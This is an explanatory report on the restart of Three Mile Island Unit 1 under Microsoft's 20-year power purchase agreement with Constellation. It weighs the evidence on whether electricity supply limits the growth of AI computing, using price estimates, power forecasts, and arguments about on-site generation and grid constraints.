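# Electricity as a constraint on AI scaling: the restart of Three Mile Island Unit 1

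## The agreement between Microsoft and Constellation

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station on a river island near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On 20 September 2024 Constellation Energy, the largest nuclear operator in the United States, announced that it would restart one of the station's two reactors, Unit 1, which had been idle for five years. Microsoft had agreed to buy all the reactor's electricity for 20 years. It wants the electricity for its data centres, which house the computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People often cite the agreement as a sign that AI is running short of electricity, but whether it is one depends largely on the agreement's terms.

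A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which energy flows, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Unit 1 can deliver about 835 MW, roughly the demand of 800,000 average American homes.

### The plant and its closure

Three Mile Island is best known for the 1979 partial meltdown of Unit 2, the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. Unit 2 never ran again, and a separate company, EnergySolutions, now owns it and is decommissioning it. In its press release on the deal, Constellation (2024) described the neighboring Unit 1 as a fully independent facility whose long-term operation the accident did not affect. Unit 1 opened in 1974, returned to service in 1985 and ran until 2019.

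The accident did hurt the site's finances, though. AP (2019) noted on the day Unit 1 closed that, with Unit 2 gone, the site had only one reactor and particularly difficult economics. Unit 1 had to cover costs, such as security and engineering staff, that two reactors would have shared.

That mattered because power plants in Pennsylvania have to compete. They sell into a wholesale market run by PJM, the organisation that also operates the electricity grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C. In 2017 the owner at the time, Exelon, began the process of closing the reactor. Fox Business, in *Exelon Moves to Pull Plug on Three Mile Island Nuclear Power Plant*, reported that the plant had made no profit in five years and had failed to clear PJM's capacity auction, in which generators compete for payments in return for a promise to be available. Exelon asked the state for help. Pennsylvania's legislators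 balked at a $500 million nuclear rescue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), which named low-cost natural gas as the dominant force in the market. On 20 September 2019 operators took the reactor offline for good, or so they thought, after 709 days of continuous running. World Nuclear News, in *Three Mile Island retired after 45 years* (2019), called that a record for the site. (Some later news items give 1999 as the closing year. That is the year in which the company bought the reactor.)

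The reactor was in excellent working order, but it closed because its power sold for less than it cost to make. Dan Eggers, the finance chief of Constellation, which Exelon had by then split off as a separate company, explained why in *Dan Eggers Interview* (Rosenberg, 2024). Gas cost around $2 per thousand cubic feet, demand for electricity was flat, and subsidised wind and solar were pushing down off-peak prices. Pennsylvania also did not pay nuclear plants for emitting no carbon. Illinois, New York and New Jersey did, and Eggers credited those payments with keeping reactors there open. A buyer willing to pay enough could solve these revenue problems and also cover the cost of running a single unit.

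### The terms

Constellation announced Microsoft as the buyer five years to the day after the shutdown, and renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center after a former chief executive of Constellation's old parent company. The contract is a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output on agreed terms, often without physical delivery to the buyer's site. *Crane Clean Energy Center* (2024), Constellation's investor slides, gives the main terms as a fixed price for the full output over 20 years, starting in 2028. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that besides energy, Microsoft gets the plant's capacity (the value of the commitment that the plant will be available when demand peaks) and its clean-energy attributes (the right to claim the power as carbon-free).

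Constellation plans to run the reactor until at least 2054, for which it needs a licence extension. Regulators had already extended Unit 1's licence once, from 40 years to 60, but it ran only to 2034. A reactor restarted in 2028, the first target, would have six years left on that licence, while the contract with Microsoft lasts 20 years. Constellation plans to apply for the extension after the restart. Before the restart, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, has to restore the plant's authority to operate, which it lacked when Microsoft signed, and state and local agencies have to issue permits. By late September 2026 the NRC had finished its environmental review, as World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported, and the reactor is now due back in 2027, a year early.

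The restart costs about $1.6 billion. Constellation's slides show the spending spread over five years, rising from $75 million in 2024 to a peak of $625 million in 2026. The largest item is a set of main power transformers, which pass the plant's electricity to the grid. Eggers told Rosenberg that nobody had preserved the equipment for reuse when the plant closed in 2019, and that the transformers had deteriorated in the weather. The steam generators, which had been replaced about a decade before the closure, were in good shape. He likened the restart to "a really big refueling outage". It costs about $1.9 million per megawatt, which is cheap for nuclear power. Eggers put the cost of a large new plant at $20 billion to $30 billion and said that Constellation would find such an investment hard to make.

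According to Eggers, the contract with Microsoft had to cover both the restart and the running costs that had forced the plant to close in 2019. The fixed price addresses the running costs. If gas becomes cheap again and market prices fall, Constellation still receives the agreed price, and Microsoft pays more than the market rate.

In November 2025, the US Department of Energy lent Constellation $1 billion towards the restart. The department's *EDF Project* page describes the loan as backed by Constellation's full credit and balance sheet, so the company owes the money even if the reactor performs poorly. Constellation pays interest, but the loan lowers its borrowing costs. Hall (2025) reported in *US Energy Secretary says Three Mile Island restart delivers on Trump administration promises* that Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, said the savings would go into upgrades at the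 plant. The loan closed 14 months after the contract, when the plant already had more than 500 employees, according to Constellation (2025), so it can hardly have been what made the restart worthwhile.

A federal tax credit on clean electricity may be worth more. In its results for the third quarter of 2024, Constellation (2024) expected the plant to qualify for the credit during its first ten years. Utility Dive put the credit at roughly $30 per MWh. At the 7 million MWh a year that Constellation expects to generate, that comes to about $210 million a year, or $2.1 billion over the decade, more than the entire restart costs. The slides' claim that the project is "100% funded by Constellation and Microsoft" therefore needs some qualification, although its main point, that no utility can pass the cost on to captive customers, is still correct.

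### Where the electricity goes

The plant will feed the PJM grid, where its power mixes with that of every other generator in the region. Microsoft's data centres will continue to draw from the grid like other customers, with no direct line from the reactor. Under the contract, Microsoft counts the reactor's output against the electricity used by its data centres in the PJM region, which are in Pennsylvania, Chicago, Virginia and Ohio, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Constellation says only that the purchase will "help match" their consumption with carbon-free energy.

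This is ordinary practice. *Data center owners turn to nuclear as potential electricity source* (2024), from the US Energy Information Administration, explains that the generator and the customer in a power purchase agreement can be at different sites, and can even produce and consume power at different times. When Unit 1 stops for refuelling, the data centres will keep running on power from other plants.

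The contract alone does not give Microsoft a new grid connection anywhere. If the company finishes a data centre in Virginia and the local grid has no room for it, Microsoft has to wait for interconnection, the studies, permissions and grid upgrades that must come before a large user may connect. A contract with a reactor in Pennsylvania does not shorten that wait, although more generation in the region may generally make the grid operator's problem easier.

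In March 2024, six months before Microsoft's agreement, Amazon's cloud division signed for up to 960 MW from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, also in Pennsylvania, for a data centre next to the plant. The power would go directly to the data centre without crossing the wider transmission network. Amazon planned to take it in steps of 120 MW and kept an option to stop at 480 MW, which the EIA saw as a sign of how uncertain future demand from data centres is. A deal like Amazon's suits a buyer who mainly lacks a grid connection, while one like Microsoft's suits a buyer who can get connected, or expects to, and who wants to be credited with adding carbon-free power to the region.

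Microsoft's *Accelerating the addition of carbon-free energy*, published on the day of the deal, presents the purchase as a step towards becoming carbon negative by 2030 (removing more carbon than the company emits) and calls the electricity "net-new". That label seems fair, because the reactor was shut and Eggers called the contract critical to the case for reviving it, so nobody would have generated this electricity without the contract. By December 2025 the emphasis had shifted to adding supply quickly. Hall quoted Microsoft's head of energy, Bobby Hollis, on the need to "add energy capacity to the grid" and on how closed reactors could do so faster than technologies still in development. Both motives can be real, but a purchase that also serves a climate target is weaker evidence of a power shortage than one made only to meet a need for power.

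### What Microsoft pays

The price is secret, and on the day of the announcement Constellation declined to say how much revenue it expected. Every published figure is therefore an analyst's estimate, based on the financial details in the company's slides. The most widely cited estimate is from the investment bank Jefferies. Srivastava's Reuters report, *Microsoft may pay Constellation premium in Three Mile Island power agreement*, gives it as $110 to $115 per MWh. (The same report wrongly attributes the 2019 closure to an "operational issue".) Two days later, Wade (2024), in *Microsoft to Pay Hefty Price for Three Mile Island Clean Power*, reported estimates of about $112 from Jefferies and "at least $100" from Bloomberg's own analysts. The often-repeated figure of $60 for wind and solar power in the same region also comes from Wade's report, which attributes it to Jefferies. In June 2025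 Meta, the owner of Facebook, signed a similar contract with Constellation for the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois. Energy Connects' *Meta's Deal for Nuclear Power Is Likely Cheaper Than Microsoft's, Jefferies Says* (2025) gives the bank's estimate of the price in that contract.

| What the price is for | Estimate per MWh | Analyst | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's contract, Unit 1 | $110–115 | Jefferies | Srivastava |
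| Microsoft's contract, Unit 1 | at least $100 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Wade |
| Microsoft's contract, Unit 1 | $98 | Morgan Stanley | Utility Dive |
| Meta's contract, Clinton | about $80 | Jefferies | Energy Connects |
| Wind and solar in the region, 2024 | about $60 | Jefferies | Wade |
| Market power, 2024 | about $50 | Morgan Stanley | Utility Dive |

On any of these estimates Microsoft pays well above the going rate, but not all the comparisons are like for like. A reactor produces power almost around the clock, unlike wind and solar plants, so part of the $50 gap pays for a steadier supply. Paul Zimbardo, the Jefferies analyst, attributed the difference between the two nuclear contracts to Clinton already running when Meta signed. The arithmetic is roughly consistent with this explanation, since an extra $30 per MWh on 7 million MWh brings in about $210 million a year, enough to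 repay the $1.6 billion restart cost in just under eight years, ignoring interest and tax. However, Clinton sells into a different regional market, and both prices are guesses by Jefferies.

A rough figure for the plant's yearly revenue takes two steps. The first needs the capacity factor, which is a plant's actual output over a period as a share of what it would produce at full power throughout. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and Constellation says that Unit 1 produced at maximum capacity 96.3% of the time in its last year of operation. Using that as the capacity factor:

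835 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.963 ≈ 7.0 million MWh a year

7.0 million MWh × $112 per MWh ≈ $790 million a year

Every input to this estimate except the number of hours is uncertain. The 835 MW is what Constellation plans to deliver. The 96.3% capacity factor is a past result, and it is high because that last year fell within the record 709-day run, with no stop for refuelling, which the plant normally does every two years. At a capacity factor of 90%, output would be 6.6 million MWh and revenue about $740 million. The price is the most uncertain input. At the 96.3% capacity factor, revenue would be $690 million with Morgan Stanley's price of $98 and $810 million with the top of Jefferies' range.

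Zimbardo's own forecast, in Wade's report, was about $785 million a year by 2030. Dividing that by $112 per MWh gives 7.0 million MWh, the output on Constellation's slides, so the bank seems to have done the same multiplication. Its forecast is therefore not independent confirmation.

At a market price of $50, Morgan Stanley's estimate implies that Microsoft is paying a premium of about $340 million a year. How much that matters depends on what the company spends on the chips that the power runs. The contract price is fixed, so the premium will change as market prices move. Hall reported in December 2025 that PJM's capacity prices had since climbed to the maximum that its auction rules allow, and Microsoft's contract includes the plant's capacity. The deal looked expensive in 2024 but may turn out to have been a reasonable hedge.

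## The case that electricity limits the growth of AI computing

Paying about twice the market price for electricity makes sense if a buyer cannot get enough of it any other way. Some policy analysts and AI companies think American technology companies are in that position, or soon will be. On this view, electricity, more than chips or money, limits how fast AI computing can grow.

### A grid with little to spare

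In 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which calls electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint on expanded U.S. computational capacity". OpenAI funded the paper and would gain from the faster permits that CSIS recommends.

The rated capacity of American power plants has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but grid operators warn that their reserve margins are shrinking. CSIS explains that coal plants closed over this period while wind and solar farms opened, and that wind and solar provide less of their rated capacity when demand peaks. PJM counts a nuclear plant at 95% of its rating, coal at 84%, gas at 78%, onshore wind at 34% and solar at 13%. CSIS applied these percentages to the whole country, a rough method because other regions use their own, and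 found that the capacity available at peak demand had stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen. This did little harm while demand was flat, but CSIS argues that every new gigawatt of data centres now needs a new gigawatt of dependable generation in the same region. By PJM's percentages, it would take about 6 GW of solar panels to match what the 835 MW Unit 1 can provide at the peak.

New power plants take years to come online. By 2025, gas-turbine makers had orders stretching past 2028, so a developer who ordered then was unlikely to generate power before 2030. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait for power had reached as much as seven years. CSIS concludes that developers care more about time to power (the time between deciding to build a data centre and having the electricity to run it) than about price or land. Its example is xAI, now part of SpaceX, which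 rented portable gas generators for its Memphis site because the grid would have taken too long, even though their unit cost was far higher than a large power plant's. CSIS also asserts that the biggest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own. This would be the best evidence that electricity is a binding limit, but CSIS gives no figures.

*Build AI in America* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic, projects that American AI will require at least 50 GW by 2028. The estimate rests mostly on outside forecasts, including one from the RAND Corporation of 117 GW worldwide by 2028, and on the United States' share of the world's data-centre power use, which is almost half. Anthropic expected a single training run to use a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of companies competing, the largest training runs would need 20 to 25 GW in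 total, and many experts expect inference (running finished models for users) to need at least as much.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes up to two years to build, but connecting a new power plant to the grid typically takes four to six. Developers need most of their permits before construction starts, so a data centre due to open in 2028 needed most of its permits by 2026. Anthropic expected electricity shortages to start limiting American AI by about 2028, but thought the government could prevent this. Most of its paper is about how.

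The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, argued in October 2024 that staying at the forefront of AI would probably require 5 GW clusters (groups of linked chips that work on one task) within five years. IFP also considered whether developers could use smaller clusters by running them for longer or leaving chips idle less often. Perfect use of the chips would shrink the cluster by a factor of 2.5 at most. Extending a training run from the 95 days that GPT-4 took to about 14 months would shrink it by another factor of 4.4. Beyond 14 months, a developer does better to wait for improved hardware and start later. Together, the two changes would shrink the cluster by a factor of 11, but fivefold annual growth in computing would cancel that reduction in 18 months.

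In IFP's main estimate, AI adds more than 130 GW of electricity demand worldwide by 2030, while US generation grows by only 30 GW. IFP infers that most new AI data centres would have to be built abroad. This inference depends heavily on the demand estimate, since the lowest of the five that IFP compares, from Goldman Sachs, is about 20 GW.

### The comparison with China

People who hold this view often point to China. CSIS counts 27 reactors built in China over a decade and two in the United States. According to IFP, China has added an average of 50 GW of generation a year since 2010, while IFP expected the United States to add about 5 GW a year. Anthropic reports that in 2024 China added more than 400 GW and the United States added "several dozen". Anthropic's figure for China is about eight times IFP's, probably because IFP counts average output and Anthropic counts rated capacity. CSIS's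 discount also applies to any part of the 400 GW that is wind and solar.

Spare capacity may matter more than growth. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity quoted in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), puts China's reserve margin (its capacity beyond peak demand) at 80% to 100% or more. American regional grids typically keep about 15%. He says China treats data centres as a convenient way to "soak up oversupply".

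Despite its abundant electricity, China does not have the largest data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia in November 2026. Its *AI data centers* puts the site's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The Huawei site uses the company's own chips, and American export controls restrict China's access to the leading ones. The scarcest input limits how fast computing can grow, and in China that input seems to be chips. The comparison therefore supports the narrower claim that, with equal access to chips, the United States would run short of power before China did.

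### From computing to power

Figures such as 5 GW for one training run come from converting a forecast of computing into a forecast of power. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The average power follows from it:

average power = training compute ÷ (operations per joule achieved × duration in seconds) × overhead

A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second. The word "achieved" is needed because chips in a training run typically reach only 30% to 40% of their rated speed. The overhead covers servers, networking, cooling and power lost in distribution around the site.

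Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, makes a convenient example. Meta trained it for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds, with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It used Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a rated power of 700 watts. At 40% of rated speed, the chip achieves 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. The overhead multiplies power by about 2.43, since each chip accounts for 1,700 watts in all:

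4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (5.7 × 10¹¹ × 6.2 × 10⁶) × 2.43 ≈ 27 million watts, or 27 MW

This matches Epoch AI's own figure, which it reached by counting Meta's 16,000 chips.

If overhead stays constant, forecasters can calculate the annual growth factor for power by dividing the growth factor for compute by the growth factors for efficiency and training duration. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) produced with Epoch AI, applies this rule to the largest training runs.

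| Yearly growth factor | Past trend | Forecast, slower power growth | Forecast, faster power growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Efficiency | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.33 |
| Duration | 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Power (compute ÷ efficiency ÷ duration) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The lower efficiency figure is the average of two historical trends, and the higher one is based on the assumption that developers also switch to less precise arithmetic, which takes less energy. Duration grows more slowly than before because many runs already last about 100 days and companies want to release models quickly. This slowdown is the main reason the forecast exceeds the past trend.

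After also allowing for uncertainty in compute growth, EPRI estimates that the power needed for the largest training run will grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, with a central estimate of 2.6. That power would rise from about 100 MW in early 2025 to between 1 and 2 GW by 2028 and between 4 and 16 GW by 2030, or roughly 9 GW in 2030 at the central rate. EPRI expects the power demand of all American AI to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW by 2030. Anthropic expected it to reach that level by 2028.

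EPRI acknowledges that the three growth rates are not independent. A company that does not want to train for longer can build a bigger cluster, as the forecast assumes, or settle for less compute, in which case its power demand grows more slowly. The forecast also estimates how much power developers would want without accounting for limits on supply, and EPRI says it is unclear whether anyone can meet that demand.

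### From a forecast to a ceiling

Forecasters estimate how much power a developer could obtain by some date, then calculate the largest training run that power would allow. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* did this in August 2024 for electricity and other inputs.

| Limit in 2030 | Supply | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
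| Power at several linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (small pieces of text or other data) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Signal delays during training | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The range for one site came from companies' plans and from what utilities said they could serve. For linked sites, Epoch AI assumed that American data centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW. Of the remaining 30 GW, the largest company might hold a third and devote 80% of its share to one training run. That gives 8 GW, with a range of 2–45 GW after accounting for uncertainty about each step.

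Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest limit on AI training, but concluded that training compute could probably still grow fourfold each year to 2030. At that rate, it would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and need some 6 GW, which is slightly too much for one site but within reach of several. Epoch AI also assumed, conservatively by its own account, that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast. A company willing to pay for new power stations three to five years ahead could get much more power.

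Single sites have since reached the bottom of the 2030 range. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW in November 2026. This is IT power, which covers the computing hardware but not the cooling. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and at that pace it would pass 5 GW before the end of 2028. Projects under construction suggest slower growth. The largest that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which implies a doubling in about 16 months. This may understate the pace because Epoch AI leaves out projects where construction has not started, but Anthropic's 5 GW data centre for 2028 looks unlikely on a single site. These figures don't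 show whether that is because power is scarce or because Anthropic overestimated demand.

Developers can still get around a local limit on power by training a model across linked sites. In October 2025 Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Two months later four of its researchers argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

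### How far 835 MW goes

Unit 1 is a large power plant, but it could supply only a small share of the AI industry's demand. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including overhead, if they ran at full power at once. Unit 1's 835 MW is 2.8% of that. It is also less than the largest single sites need. Colossus 2, second in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking, has about 946 MW of IT power. For operators outside the big cloud companies, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.4 by default to estimate a site's total draw. That gives about 1,320 MW for Colossus 2, of which Unit 1 could supply 63%.

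The same conversion gives the largest training run that the reactor could support in 100 days, on these assumptions:

- One cluster receives all 835 MW for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), with no interruptions and no losses on the way. Microsoft's contract does not work like this, since the power goes into the grid.
- The chip is Nvidia's B200, which needs about 2,000 watts including overhead, so the reactor can run 417,500 of them.
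- Each chip has a rated speed of 2.27 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 127% more than the H100.
- The cluster achieves 35% of the rated speed, the middle of the typical range.

417,500 × 2.27 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Achieving 30% or 40% instead would change the result to 2.5 × 10²⁷ or 3.3 × 10²⁷. If overhead brings each chip to 2,500 watts, as Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 implies, the original result falls to 2.3 × 10²⁷. Eight-bit arithmetic could at most double the original result. The B200 first shipped in late 2024, and two more years of efficiency gains at the historical rate of 26% to 40% a year would raise the result by 60% to 95%.

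A training run of 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP is about seven times the size of the one for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, and about 1.5% of the size that Epoch AI's trend gives for 2030. At EPRI's central growth rate, the largest training run will need 835 MW around spring 2027, the year the reactor is due to restart, and 2.6 times as much a year later.

### More plans than the grid can carry

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects in its latest World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (a billion MWh) a year by 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That is about double the 485 terawatt-hours they used in 2025, and roughly 140 times what Unit 1 should produce in a year. The projection covers all data centres, including those that do no AI work.

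Citing the same outlook, O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *Data centers and AI* that 93 large AI sites now under construction will need around 50 GW, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. In several major markets, announced data centres would need more power than the entire local system supplies at its peak. Delivering the power is a bigger problem than generating it. A data centre takes two or three years to build, and a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long.

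Announced projects are a poor measure of demand, however. IFP noted that competition for spare capacity produces many speculative requests for power. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines as bottlenecks, but also two outside electricity: memory chips and the advanced packaging that AI chips require. Some of the delay may be avoidable. According to IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 GW of projects, both power plants and large users, are stuck in connection queues worldwide, and better use of the grid with more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 GW of them to connect. The IEA still projects rapid growth, though it would be faster with more grid capacity.

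### What the restart adds to the case

CSIS welcomes the restart of Unit 1 as a source of dependable power fairly close to Northern Virginia, but says few other reactors can follow. It calls restarts "structurally limited" because every closed American reactor except Unit 1, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa is too far into decommissioning. Those three total about 2.2 GW, less than 5% of the 50 GW that Anthropic expected AI to need by 2028. Weeks after Microsoft signed, IFP likewise listed the reopening among deals for existing nuclear capacity, "which is limited". This suggests that technology companies have used up the easy sources of power and are now turning to the last few closed reactors that can be restarted.

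This argument is partly right. Microsoft probably would not have agreed to pay so much for a reactor that needed years of work if dependable, carbon-free power had been easy to find, and at most one or two more deals like it are possible. But a buyer without Microsoft's climate target could have considered gas, including gas plants built on its own site.

A shortage can also raise the price of electricity without limiting growth. If electricity were a hard limit, more money would not buy more computing in time, but Microsoft's money is bringing back 835 MW. Finished buildings or chips standing idle until Unit 1 restarts would be evidence of a limit, and neither CSIS nor IFP identifies any.

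The restart is even weaker evidence about transmission, where delays are worst. CSIS wants the federal government to push through the Piedmont Reliability Project, a proposed power line in Maryland that would help carry electricity from Three Mile Island to Northern Virginia but faces political opposition in the state. Microsoft's contract pays for a reactor and not for that line, so it reveals little about how scarce transmission is.

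## The case that electricity raises costs and causes delays but sets no ceiling

If money can buy more electricity in time, a shortage makes AI computing more expensive and delays it but does not stop its growth. *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 essay by Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain, makes this case, arguing that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think". It appeared in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's opinion newsletter, which does not necessarily reflect the views of the institute as a whole. The essay departs less from Epoch AI's 2024 forecast than its title suggests, because that forecast used a deliberately cautious estimate of electricity supply.

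Ostrovsky (2026) points out in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that energy costs little compared with hardware, so an operator who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

### Microsoft's premium against the cost of chips

The contract for Unit 1 allows a rough test. Microsoft pays a premium of about $50 per MWh, which on 7.0 million MWh comes to roughly $350 million a year. For the cost of a data centre, the New Carlisle site in Indiana gives a current figure. Epoch AI puts its capital costs at $35 billion for about 1.1 GW. Suppose that a site as large as Unit 1 costs the same per gigawatt to build and equip, and that its owner writes off the whole sum over five years:

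$35 billion ÷ 1.1 GW × 0.835 GW ≈ $26.6 billion

$26.6 billion ÷ 5 years ≈ $5.3 billion a year

$350 million ÷ $5.3 billion ≈ 6.6%

The premium therefore adds less than 7% to the yearly cost. At the top of Jefferies' price range and a market price of $50, it adds 8.6%. Writing off the site over ten years, a long life for chips, raises the first figure to 13%. Including interest and staff in the yearly cost would make the premium's share smaller.

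Idle hardware costs far more than the premium. At $5.3 billion a year, hardware that is finished but has no power wastes about $440 million a month, which is more than a full year of the premium. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the wider cost of delay and finds that opening a year late costs a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. On that estimate, a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual price of power to open a year sooner, and Microsoft is paying about double. Scaled up to 835 MW, Carnegie's figure is $4.2 billion, while 20 years of the premium are worth about $3.4 billion today at a discount rate of 8%. The contract would therefore pay for itself if it brought 835 MW of computing forward by ten months.

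The deal may not bring any data center capacity online sooner, because it comes with no grid connection. But the calculation shows why a company might pay such a price without being desperate. On this reading, the deal shows that Microsoft was willing to pay, but is little evidence of whether it could have found the power elsewhere.

The cost argument is incomplete, though, because paying more helps only if someone can deliver more power soon. If supply were fixed, buyers who care little about the price of electricity would bid it up to many times the market rate and still get no more of it.

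### Gas plants at the data centre

The grid is slow to add supply. The insurance broker Howden estimates that data centres' demand for power is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2% (Arshad 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). Developers who can't wait are turning to on-site generation, meaning power plants built at a data centre to supply it directly, with little or no use of the public grid. According to Ostrovsky, xAI used gas turbines to bring a data centre of 140 MW, about a sixth of Unit 1's capacity, online in 122 days.

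Microsoft itself has contracted for much more on-site power than it will get from the reactor. SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that covers chips and data centres, reported in September that the company had signed for over 5 GW since January, six times the capacity of Unit 1. Chevron, the oil company, accounts for 2.7 GW of that. Google, long the most reluctant of the large companies to use on-site gas, is installing 930 MW of turbines at one campus and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming. Most of this capacity is still on order, and the grid still serves most American data centres. But *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, forecasts that on-site power will supply well over half of new data centres from 2028.

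Developers have been able to buy other machines that turn gas into electricity, despite the shortage of large turbines that critics point to. In May 2025 the energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, described turbines as "sold out for 6+ years". A year later Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that developers had got round the full order books of GE Vernova and Siemens far more easily than many had feared, by buying from companies that had not been major suppliers to data centres, such as Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and the engine makers Wärtsilä and Bergen.

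Air pollution is harder to avoid. xAI's turbines in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls, and University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed them. Ostrovsky notes that many data centres are far from dense housing. Still, 122 days is a poor guide to how long a developer needs when regulators require pollution controls and a full air permit first.

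According to an essay in the journal American Affairs, most states also make it illegal for the AI industry to supply its own power, because they protect local utility monopolies. Microsoft's 5 GW suggests that developers still find enough sites or legal arrangements to build, but these laws narrow their choice of sites.

### Transformers and neighbours

On-site generation still requires electrical equipment. Kennedy (2026), in *Power Is the First AI Policy*, reports that the wait for a transformer is now four or five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. That figure may be unreliable, because the same essay puts data centres' worldwide electricity use this year at more than 1,000 terawatt-hours, a level that the IEA expects only around 2030. But Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* also lists transformers as badly constrained, along with transmission lines and gas turbines,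 and describes these shortages as unlikely to be fully resolved in the next few years.

A developer can order transformers before it has chosen a site, so the wait hurts latecomers most. A five-year queue for a component causes delay, and plans made today for 2028 may already be too late, but the queue does not limit how many the factories can make in year six.

Local opposition is less predictable. *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026) found that resistance had risen along with forecasts of demand, and Arshad reported in November that voters had just increased the pressure. Electricity bills are one grievance. Kennedy cites a Carnegie Mellon University analysis projecting that data centres and cryptocurrency mining will raise the average American bill by 8% by 2030, and by more than 25% in the markets with the highest demand. In the mid-Atlantic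 and Midwest, wholesale prices rose by 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Ostrovsky reports that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centres, although some in the industry blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts instead.

A developer refused by one county can try another, at the expense of time. But the alternatives are fewer than the size of the country suggests. Researchers at HEC Paris, a French business school, identified about 113 GW of planned American data centres in 136 counties, with 60% of the capacity in just 20. If those 20 counties turned against data centres, or a large state banned them, money would not help much because developers would still need permission to build. Of all the replies, this one comes closest to describing a real ceiling.

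### Using the existing grid differently

A grid needs enough power plants to meet its few hours of highest demand, and many stand idle for the rest of the year. Data centres that cut their use during those hours would need fewer new plants. Ostrovsky gives an estimate that cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, through partial shutdowns at peak times, would free 76 GW of capacity on the American grid. That cut equals shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year, or running at half power for 44. With the five-year write-off above, leaving equipment idle for that long would cost an 835 MW site about $13 million a year, under 4% of the premium Microsoft pays.

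On paper, 76 GW would close the national gap. S&P Global estimates that the US has about 70 GW of spare generating capacity in the tightest hours, while new data centres have requested about 85 GW by 2030. The gap is wider than 15 GW because serving 85 GW reliably takes about 100 GW of capacity, and much of the spare capacity is in the wrong regions. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* also says that planned generation looks sufficient on paper and that the critical bottleneck is elsewhere.

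Ostrovsky concedes that if cutting back were easy, operators would already do it, but data centres need high, steady power, particularly for training. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* notes that utilities still plan connections for the worst case, in which every data centre draws its maximum at the worst moment. A developer who offers to cut back therefore gains little. Shorter peaks also do not make up for a missing power line. The 76 GW is best understood as an upper estimate of what better rules and software could release.

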